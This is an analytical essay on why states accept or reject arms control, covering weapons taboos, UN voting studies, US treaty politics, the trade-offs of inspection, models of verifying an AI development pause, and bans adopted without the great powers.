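The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither the cruelty of gas nor its military limits can explain why states have treated it as uniquely shameful. Shells and flamethrowers also kill horribly, and armies have accepted many other weapons that seemed outrageous at first. Price traced the difference to the Hague ban on gas shells in 1899. The ban established gas as a separate category of weapon, and later agreements built on that even though armies had used gas in the First World War. In Price's account, governments also came to associate avoiding gas with being civilised.

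Nina Tannenwald made a related argument about nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). Fear of retaliation may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but not why the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons against opponents that had none, such as North Vietnam and Iraq. Tannenwald found that American officials increasingly regarded their use as unacceptable. Even officials who disliked the taboo had to take it into account. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they needed to break it down, which suggests that they already felt constrained by it.

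Sceptics reply that norms hold best where weapons are of little use. The CCW agreements that restrict lasers also ban weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bullet that leaves glass in the body, which would make the wound harder to treat without doing more to win the battle. An army would give up no military advantage by accepting a ban on it. Gas is more useful than such a bullet, but much less so against a prepared enemy. Nuclear weapons also had practical drawbacks in Korea and Vietnam, where there were few suitable targets and using them risked bringing in China or the Soviet Union.

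A survey experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, published as *Atomic Aversion* in 2013, supports the sceptics. They asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, only about one in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. But people answering a hypothetical question may be less inhibited than a president who would have to give the order.

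Fear of retaliation may also explain restraint. Scharre and Lamberth argue that it restrains armies in wartime more than "international opprobrium" does. The record of gas use after 1918 mostly supports them. The main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, but Italy had used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, and neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Iraq later used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and the Syrian government used it against rebels and civilians. A capability gap therefore seems to weaken restraint in using gas, because the stronger side has less reason to fear retaliation.

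Usefulness and norms are also hard to separate, because a norm can make a weapon less useful. Officers who do not expect permission to use gas have little reason to train with it or buy better equipment for it, and after twenty years of neglect it may seem ineffective. The best evidence that norms matter independently would be a government that refused to use a weapon against an enemy unable to retaliate, even though its commanders considered the weapon effective. Some of Tannenwald's cases come close, but historians disagree about how effective nuclear weapons would have been in them.

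Even if Tannenwald is right about the nuclear taboo, it restricts only the use of nuclear weapons. The United States could observe it and still keep the largest or second-largest arsenal in the world, so the taboo is poor evidence that a leading state would give up its lead because of a norm.

### Rivalry and votes at the United Nations

Individual cases can't show how often any of these explanations holds. Tobias Risse's dissertation, *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022), uses votes in the UN General Assembly to study almost every country at once. Risse and a student assistant read 1,178 resolutions adopted between 1994 and 2017 and judged whether each would strengthen or weaken arms control. About three-quarters clearly strengthened it. On these, a vote in favour scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a vote against 0. Risse reversed the scores for the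 few resolutions that weakened arms control and left out those that were mainly about something else.

Japan had the highest average score, 0.980, and the United States the lowest, 0.808. Resolutions on nuclear weapons averaged 0.907, compared with about 0.98 for those on chemical, biological and conventional weapons.

Risse first tested whether an external threat makes a state less willing to support limits, as many scholars of international relations have assumed. The analysis covered 135,868 votes by 169 countries and controlled for lasting differences between countries, years and repeated resolutions, as well as wealth, democracy, alliances and other factors. Having a rival state lowered support by 0.001, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result for states in a military dispute was just as small.

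A finding of no significant effect can mean that a study had too little data to detect one. To check, Risse set the smallest effect that would matter at 0.005, roughly one vote in a hundred moving one step, for example from support to abstention. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for both measures of threat excluded a fall in support that large. The published version, *External threats and state support for arms control* (Risse 2024), also reports no significant effect. It suggests that threats may have no influence on support for arms control, or may have opposite effects that cancel out, because a limit restricts both a state and its rival.

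A second analysis, of 159,423 votes, separated rivals by strength. Risse counted China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States as major powers. Among other states, rivalry with a major power lowered support by about 0.010, equivalent to two one-step changes in every hundred votes. Among the major powers, it had no clear effect. The negative effect on weaker states was statistically significant in every version of the analysis, but the difference between the two groups was significant in only some. Risse's 2025 article from this work reached the same conclusion and is summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*.

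Risse attributes the result to bargaining power. Major powers can shape an agreement so that it restricts their weaker rivals more than themselves, and those rivals are aware of this. During the negotiation of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, North Korea complained that the text favoured exporters over importers. Risse also found that major powers were more supportive of arms control when they had a weaker rival, though he warns against reading too much into a result based on so few countries.

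This pattern is the opposite of what the simple claim predicts, and closer to Maurer's account of arms control for "advantage". But most of the weaker states in the analysis were non-contenders in the technologies at issue, so the result is better evidence about non-contenders than about followers.

The dissertation contains more direct evidence on capability, which Risse included only as a control. A state's share of the world's military and industrial resources had no effect on its overall support for arms control. Owning nuclear weapons lowered support by 0.057, equivalent to a one-step drop on about eleven of every hundred votes. That is more than five times the effect of having a major-power rival. NATO members, most of which have no nuclear weapons but rely on American ones for protection, scored 0.012 lower than other states.

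These figures suggest that states resist limits on weapons that they own or depend on, whether or not they lead in them. Pakistan, for example, owns nuclear weapons but is far from being a leader in them. The analysis may also understate the effect of general power, because it controls for nuclear ownership and the most powerful states tend to have nuclear weapons. In a separate analysis of conventional weapons, which did not control for nuclear ownership, states with greater resources were slightly but significantly less supportive of limits.

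In that analysis, governments fighting civil wars were also more supportive of limits on conventional weapons, by 0.008. Risse read 446 of their speeches to find out why. Of the 122 that referred to the war, 95 per cent mentioned benefits of arms control, such as keeping weapons from rebels or reducing harm to civilians. Only 24 per cent mentioned the drawbacks of limiting the government's own supply. Colombia and India defended transfers between sovereign states, and Colombia also wanted to cut off illegal supplies to rebels. A government that wants both is asking for a limit that preserves its advantage over rebels.

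The main weakness of all these results is that they rely on votes for UN resolutions, which are not binding, so a government can vote for one and then ignore it. Almost 92 per cent of the votes that Risse scored were in favour of arms control, and many resolutions passed without a formal vote. Risse replies that governments may be more honest when nothing depends on their answer. But even if a government honestly prefers a world with fewer missiles, its vote does not show how many missiles it would give up to get one.

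The sample also includes only resolutions the assembly adopted, and the scoring does not distinguish limits that preserve a lead from limits that erase one. The studies are therefore good evidence against the idea that threatened states always reject arms control, but they test only indirectly whether leading states do.

Support may also depend on who proposes a limit. Peace Research Center Prague describes another study by Risse, in which democracies supported limits on conventional weapons regardless of who proposed them, but supported nuclear limits only when democracies took the lead.

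### Changes of government in Washington

The United States' scores in the UN data changed sharply while its rank barely moved. They averaged 0.843 under Presidents Clinton and Obama, but 0.742 under George W. Bush. This gap of about 0.10 is ten times the effect that Risse found for smaller states with a major-power rival.

American decisions on treaties, which have greater consequences than votes, show a similar pattern. Between 1963 and 2021 the United States made 24 main decisions to join, reject, extend or leave arms control treaties. It supported the treaty in 15 cases and refused to join, failed to ratify or withdrew in the other nine. Eight of those nine came after the Soviet Union dissolved, when the American lead was wider, so at first sight they fit the claim that leaders resist restrictions.

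Domestic politics better explains the individual decisions. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a determined minority can block it. Five of the nine refusals came under Republican presidents when the Senate had a large, strongly conservative group of Republicans. They include the withdrawals from the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which had allowed unarmed observation flights, and the refusal to join the ban on cluster munitions. Three more came under Democratic presidents, when critics could argue that a treaty bound the United States more tightly than its rivals. These were the second SALT agreement, the landmine ban and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999.

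The ninth refusal, the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, does not fit either pattern. The president was a Republican and the conservative group was smaller, but both were also true in 1991 and 2002, when the United States supported agreements to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The four conditions (the president's party, the strength of Senate conservatives, whether the terms were reciprocal, and whether the Cold War had ended) correctly separate support from refusal in the other 21 decisions. But six of the sixteen possible combinations of these conditions never occurred, so the pattern rests on few cases.

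American support for the New START treaty of 2010, which limits American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, depended heavily on individual senators and presidents. President Obama won over thirteen Republican senators, partly by increasing his planned spending on the nuclear arsenal to 85 billion dollars, while twenty-six Republicans voted against the treaty. President Trump declined to extend it without new terms, and President Biden extended it within weeks of taking office. Neither the American position relative to Russia nor the usefulness of the weapons changed much between the two presidents' decisions.

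Relative capability still entered the domestic argument. Opponents of the test ban complained that adversaries could continue testing underground while the United States obeyed the rules. Members of Congress had objected in 1972 that the first SALT agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles. These treaties looked unfair partly because opponents feared giving a rival an advantage, so treating their objections purely as domestic politics would understate the influence of relative capability.

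### What rank still explains

A state's relative capability in a weapon poorly predicts whether it will support a ban on that weapon. The United States gave up biological weapons and blinding lasers although it led or nearly led in both, and states far behind the leaders in nuclear weapons have kept theirs. Whether a state has a good substitute explains these choices better. Changes of government explain reversals that neither rank nor usefulness can.

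A state's rank in overall military power explains more. Both weapons the United States gave up might have helped weaker opponents threaten its forces or cities cheaply. The United States could accept a ban because it would still be the stronger side without them, and it had reason to want one because its opponents would lose a way of catching up. A weaker state with no nuclear weapons or modern air force would have given up more by accepting the same ban.

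A state's rank also helps to explain the terms it demands once it is willing to accept some limit, as states were in the Washington Naval Treaty and the NPT. Whether the strongest states get the terms they want depends partly on domestic politics and on whether other states will accept the bargain. We should therefore expect the leading state to resist a limit most firmly when it covers a technology that the state's overall advantage depends on and that has no substitute.

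## How the need for inspection limits agreement between rivals

A leader and a follower can both want a limit on the same terms and still fail to agree because neither can safely let the other check its compliance. A team that visits a base to look for banned weapons also finds out what else is there and how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating isn't enough to explain these failures, because a state that intends to comply could prove it by opening its bases and factories, which would cost far less than an arms race.

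### The condition for a deal

In the basic model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. In each period, the two states divide disputed stakes worth 1 in total. The monitoring state can respond to arming with an attack or an arms race. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period's payoff relative to this one's | 0.9 |
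| λ | Chance that one period of effort to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of that effort | 0.05 |
| N | What the monitored state can expect once it has armed | 5 |
| V | What it can expect without a deal, or if the other side catches it | 3 |
| S | What the two states save together by making a deal | 0.263 |
| τ | Chance that monitors detect an attempt in the period when it happens | To be found |
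| M | What the monitoring state can expect from a conflict | 5 without inspectors |

The monitoring state can use the savings to reward compliance, and stop if it discovers an attempt to arm. This deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − V) − k.

The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance that an attempt becomes known, either because it succeeds or because monitors detect it. The right side is the expected gain from the attempt, minus its cost. With these numbers, τ must be at least 0.50.

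If spies and satellites can't achieve that, the monitored state has to admit inspectors, and a second condition applies:

M + [λN + (1 − λ)V − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

M now includes any advantage the monitoring state would gain in a conflict from what its inspectors found. The expression in brackets is what the monitored state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal has to offer each state at least as much as these alternatives, and the stakes are worth only 10 over all periods, so M can't exceed about 6.9.

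A deal is therefore possible only if some level of inspection raises τ to 0.50 without pushing M above 6.9. A more decisive weapon narrows the range. If N is 6, τ must be at least 0.92 and M at most 6.8.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspection reveals nothing useful in a conflict and the monitoring state can react before much arming has happened. An appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other. If inspection would expose either state too much, they can't make a deal that depends on inspection.

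### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of the presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons work and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

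Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them and the 2003 war would not have happened. This assumes that the American government would have left Saddam in power once it had proof that Iraq had disarmed, which is doubtful given how long it had tried to remove him.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one soon. Land and air forces were harder to count, because conscription gave states large reserves and factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Allied inspectors had monitored German disarmament in the 1920s, so governments knew that checks could work, and France insisted on them for any wider treaty. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found how far its military stocks had run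 down. Ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but accepted a similar limit in the first SALT agreement in 1972. The freeze would have required inspections of missile factories, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately did not want either. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites, which could reliably count silos and submarines but not missiles, so the agreement limited launchers. They also acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons. It had caught up by 1972, so either its improved rank or the easier inspection could explain its change of mind.

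The INF Treaty is better evidence. Satellites could not keep track of the small, mobile missiles it covered, and in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. As a treaty became more likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could then visit plants with stealth and radar secrets. Some called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast-cereal factory to inspectors.

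The two sides settled on narrower inspections. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, and the two missiles had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could identify an SS-20 by its second stage without revealing other details of the SS-25. Negotiators had already agreed which missiles to eliminate, but they argued about inspection until less than a month before the signing.

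### Whether the leader or the follower has more to lose

Inspection can reveal methods that a leader doesn't want its rival to copy, as well as weaknesses that a follower may want to hide, such as forces too small to survive a well-aimed attack. In 1951 the CIA assessed which superpower would gain more from mutual inspection. It expected the Soviet Union, then far behind in nuclear weapons, to "gain heavily" from a close look at American atomic research. But it expected the United States to learn more about general matters such as training, equipment and the economy, because the Soviet Union was so secretive.

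The Soviet Union usually objected to inspection more than the United States did. A 1963 American paper attributed this mainly to fear that inspectors would help the United States find targets for an attack on Soviet forces. Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness. Khrushchev could hardly have boasted about his missiles if inspectors had been counting them. As late as 1986, the chief of the Soviet general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned the leadership that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions there.

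American enthusiasm for inspection tended to fade when it became a real prospect. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse. In 1991 it opposed stronger checks under the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, even though the huge Soviet programme had come to light. Which side objects more therefore depends on how open each society is and what other secrets weapons inspections could expose, as well as on relative capability.

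These objections are not permanent. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in one state makes them more likely, because its rival becomes less sure what to expect. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat will not sign anything. If a new leader or a domestic crisis lowers that to nearer 50 per cent, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. If governments previously expected each other to cooperate, new doubt leads them only to replace an informal understanding with a written agreement and light reporting.

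In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying how much the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections had weakened Reagan. Vaynman thinks the two sides' doubts about each other probably made the INF Treaty possible. If so, rivals can become able to reach a deal without a change in their rank or technology, although both still need a form of inspection they can tolerate.

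Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that governments also change their minds about how much secrecy they need, as Soviet leaders did in the mid-1980s. They suggest that better satellites, joint research on verification and third-party inspectors could reduce what a state has to reveal. Such inspectors help only if both sides trust them to keep secrets, and the CIA's use of UN teams in Iraq gives states a reason to doubt that they will.

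### Civilian and military uses

How much inspectors need to see depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 weapons technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Some technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases in total. Monitors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

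| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970; agreements face few obstacles | 16 cases, including warships and tanks; agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology; agreements are possible with close inspection or a narrow scope | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons; almost no agreements |

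Nuclear technology shows why it matters both how closely inspectors must look and what else they learn. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because inspectors learn little about their armed forces from a nuclear plant. West German officials worried in 1967 about industrial espionage, but also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow and give it less reason to attack.

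Vaynman and Volpe call it a "dead zone" when a technology's military and civilian uses are similar and the technology is widely integrated. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they still count as support for their theory because states cannot verify it properly. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a treaty in the dead zone counts as support if its verification is poor.

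Space technology moved into the dead zone in the 1970s, when spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In his 1984 report to Congress, Reagan rejected a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons as unverifiable and warned that inspections could disclose American secrets. Vaynman and Volpe regard these problems as the main obstacle to a ban. Expected rank offers another explanation, since the United States was about to test a superior weapon. Both explanations may be right, but a government that wants a weapon has a motive to exaggerate how hard a ban would be to verify.

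### Applying both tests to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and to verify an agreement, governments would have to let rivals examine a technology used throughout their armed forces and economies. They suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what states build, though states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

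This prediction goes beyond their evidence, which covers 24 technologies, all of them weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. They left out technologies that only improve other equipment, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as this kind of enabling technology.

A limit on frontier development would apply to the most capable systems whoever used them, so it also would not require observers to tell military AI from civilian AI. But they would need to tell a prohibited training run from permitted work, which is difficult too. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains that AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. Outsiders might notice a large new data centre, much as the Admiralty expected to notice a battleship, but they could not see what its chips were doing. A cap on the number of chips should therefore need less intrusive inspection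 than a pause in training.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would probably be severe inside the data centre. An inspector with enough access to confirm that a company is doing only safety research might also learn how its best models work, which would hurt the leader more than the follower. The follower might fear revealing how far behind it was, or which facilities were the best targets for sabotage. An instrument like the X-ray device at the Soviet factory, which revealed little beyond whether a missile was of the banned type, would ease both sides' fears.

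### The time left to respond

Inspection deters cheating only if the state that discovers it still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models this for a 36-month pause between two countries, with the follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader halts, it has fewer and fewer ideas left to offer as the follower approaches. If the follower's own research speed is constant, it catches up after

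T = (1/q) × ln(1 + qG/a)

months, where G is the capability gap, q is the share of it that the leader's ideas close each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

In Gan's main example, where research also speeds up over time, the leader's ideas account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halts. Gan took the catch-up time and the follower's six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81 per cent from them, so none of these figures is a measurement.

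In the example, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that begins to cheat later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if it begins cheating at the start, 8.6 months if it begins after one year, and 5.7 months if it begins after two.

To find out how much monitoring this requires, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, which costs each country 27m. If they discover it in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff. Cheating does not pay if

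m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)]/w = 0.383/w,

where w is the number of months available to respond. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause.

Monitoring can deter cheating without being very reliable, because a country caught in time loses so much. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch a cheating country in time in only about 32 per cent of cases.

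| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research extends cooperation by making the pause safer, which gives both countries more reason to keep it. If monitoring costs half as much, the limit is 31.8 months because the pause would then end before a cheating follower could catch up.

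### Why near-equality can make a pause harder to keep

A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring it from doing so would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would accept. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could at least begin.

If the two countries are equal in capability as well, whichever one cheats immediately takes the lead, and the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, a pause never works at the original monitoring cost, but if the lead must be 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

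Vaynman and Volpe note that many analysts think arms control requires parity, and that China seems unwilling to consider arms control before it catches up with the United States. If China took the same view of AI, it would be ready to negotiate just when a pause had become hardest to keep. Egel and Vaynman argue that governments should reconsider whether parity is necessary and explore deals with unequal terms.

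A wider lead could give the leader more time to respond, but it could also make the follower more likely to cheat. In the main example, each country expects to have half the control over the outcome of a race. If the leader instead expects 55 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and cooperation ends at month 10.8.

Gan had no evidence for estimating the payoffs, so the months in these examples are not forecasts. The example also assumes that a follower wins something important by overtaking a paused leader, although in the same calibration the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first. Greater danger doesn't necessarily help cooperation. If a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, as in the underlying scenario, the leader at first prefers waiting to restarting, so it has no credible way to deter cheating.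 Safety research gradually makes a restart less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The model also includes the cost of monitoring but not the harm that inspectors' discoveries could do, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory. Including this harm would make agreement harder, especially between near-equals, who need the most monitoring. Inspectors might also take the leader's ideas home, which would help the follower catch up and would give the leader less time to respond.

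## Weapons bans adopted without the leading powers

States that want a ban can adopt one before the leading powers agree on its terms or on inspectors. Since 1997, coalitions of mostly smaller countries have written treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, accepting that the United States, Russia and China would probably stay out. A treaty binds only its members, so any effect on those three must come indirectly, through lost suppliers, pressure from allies or fear of disapproval.

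### Getting round a veto

In 1996 the CCW's consensus rule prevented a ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Canada then invited the countries that favoured a ban to negotiate one outside the CCW. Erickson's *Changing History?* describes how the organisers dropped the consensus rule and refused the exceptions that the United States wanted. Under the new rules, two-thirds of the delegations could adopt a text. In Ottawa in December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits using, making, stockpiling and transferring the mines.

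Norway took the same course in 2007, after the CCW had stalled on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In May 2008, 107 countries adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which opened for signature in Oslo that December. Austria, Mexico and several other countries used the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, to call a conference on banning nuclear weapons. In July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against. Some campaigners now want to move the autonomous weapons talks out of the CCW too.

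A majority also has to write rules that don't let any single country stop a treaty from taking effect. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it by a large majority. But the treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, including India, the United States and China, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries, the cluster munitions convention by 30 and the nuclear ban by 50, and all three are in force.

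Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty tried to secure American support instead. According to Erickson, they delayed negotiations until they had that support in late 2009, kept the consensus rule that Washington insisted on, and left out transfers to non-state groups. Iran, North Korea and Syria then blocked the treaty in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it the next month by 154 votes to 3. The concessions weakened the treaty, but the United States only signed it and never ratified it. In 2019 President Trump announced that the country would not ratify it.

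### Who stayed out

Technical leadership explains little about which countries joined the landmine ban, because almost any country can make mines. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the ban's campaigners, lists 31 countries outside the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas. Most of these nine have large stocks, a land border with a hostile neighbour, or both. The United States has no such border, but it wanted to keep the option of using mines to defend South Korea. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, did not join until 2012.

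Support for the ban on cluster munitions does not follow technological rank either. Erickson notes that in the 1970s only the United States, Britain, France and Germany had the technology. Britain, France and Germany later joined the ban. The treaty's definition made joining easier, because it exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet is heavy enough, can find a single target and has electronic devices to destroy or disable itself. German and French companies already made artillery shells that qualified. The United States and Russia, which had used the older types in recent wars and considered them useful, did not join. Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia, which all border Russia, never joined either.

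All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 conference that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, including Pakistan and North Korea, which are far from leading in nuclear weapons. North Korea stayed away even though it had voted in October 2016 to start the negotiations, so its vote was a poor guide to what it would accept. No NATO member has joined the treaty.

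Britain and France gave up their landmines and cluster munitions but kept their nuclear weapons. Their general military rank was much the same in each case, so it cannot explain the difference. Both had other ways to do what mines and cluster munitions did, but neither thought it had a substitute for nuclear deterrence.

### What changed outside the treaties

Campaigners collect most of the evidence on non-members, and they have reasons to credit the bans and to warn that the bans are in danger. The landmine figures below come mainly from ICBL-CMC, and the cluster munition figures from Erickson and Mines Action Canada (2026).

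| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 | More than 70 |
| Past producers | More than 50 countries | At least 34 countries | Ten countries, including South Africa |
| Recent producers outside the treaty | 12 listed in 2025, 4 of them apparently active | 18 listed in 2026, with new production in 9 | All nine nuclear-armed states keep their arsenals |
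| Recent use by non-members | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand | None |
| Stocks destroyed by members | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions | None, as members had none |

The fall in the number of producers is weak evidence about non-members, because most of the countries that stopped production also joined the treaties. The main countries that stopped making landmines without joining the treaty against them were the United States, Egypt, Israel and Nepal.

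China's stock of mines may have shrunk much more. Campaigners once estimated it at 110 million, and in 2014 the Chinese government put it below 5 million. But the first figure was a guess by outsiders, and China may have destroyed some mines because the CCW prohibited them.

American policy has moved both towards and away from the landmine treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause that decision. In 2014 President Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula. President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 and promised not to export the mines. For several years, then, the United States followed much of a treaty it had refused to join, but in November 2024 Biden broke his own policy by sending mines to Ukraine, a partner at war that needed them.

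The cluster munitions ban affected American industry more directly. In 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, which was using them in Yemen. That August Textron, the last American manufacturer, said it would stop making them because orders had fallen and foreign sales had become hard to get approved. In 2017 the Dutch peace group PAX counted 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in companies that made cluster munitions. In 2018 it counted 88, with $9 billion invested. Much of that decline occurred because American companies left the business, so it is not evidence that banks forced them to stop.

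The change did not last once demand returned. The United States transferred cluster munitions to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress it planned to transfer nearly 50,000 more, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). Mines Action Canada reports signs that the United States intends to resume production itself.

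The nuclear ban has had much less effect. No nuclear-armed state has joined it or disarmed. In March 2021, two months after the treaty took effect, Britain raised its stockpile ceiling from 225 warheads to 260. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 350 warheads at the start of 2021 and at least 600 at the start of 2025. By campaigners' count, the number of financial institutions with money in companies that work on nuclear weapons fell from 338 in 2021 to 260 in early 2025. But those companies could still raise hundreds of billions of dollars, and their main customers are governments that intend to keep buying.

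### Norms without great powers

The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change what governments consider acceptable even if the strongest states refuse to join. When most countries accept a clear rule with no exceptions, they start to judge outsiders by it. Outsiders that care about their reputation may adjust their policies, or at least feel obliged to justify what they do. Erickson similarly finds that many powerful states outside the landmine treaty have generally complied with it.

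Sceptics argue that such norms restrain only states with little need of the weapon, an objection they also raise to the taboos on gas and nuclear weapons. During the landmine campaign, retired officers argued that the mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. Erickson thinks their low value also helps explain why the powers that opposed the treaty did not try harder to block it.

Bower and the sceptics would predict different behaviour from a state outside a ban when its need for the banned weapon increases, and the evidence mostly supports the sceptics. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaigners' first survey in 1999. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Thailand, which belongs to the landmine treaty but not the cluster munitions convention, used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025.

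Some states outside the convention have still limited their use of cluster munitions in wartime. American and British forces used nearly 13,000 of them in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The last confirmed American use was a single strike in Yemen in 2009, even though the United States later fought a long air campaign against Islamic State. But it also had far more guided bombs by then, so it may have had less use for the older weapons. Saudi Arabia offers slightly better evidence of restraint. In December 2016, while still at war in Yemen, it admitted it had used British-made cluster munitions there and said it would stop. Britain, a member of the convention, was one of its main arms suppliers and had been under pressure over the bombs. Saudi Arabia could also turn to other weapons, but the timing suggests it wanted to protect its relations with a supplier.

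### The withdrawals since 2025

Between March 2025 and February 2026, five countries bordering Russia left one or both of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that more countries have left the landmine treaty than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty.

| Country | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect | Position since |
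|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 | First country to leave |
| Estonia and Latvia | Landmines | 27 December 2025 | Free to acquire mines |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 27 December 2025 | Has said it will produce mines |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 January 2026 | Plans to acquire about a million |
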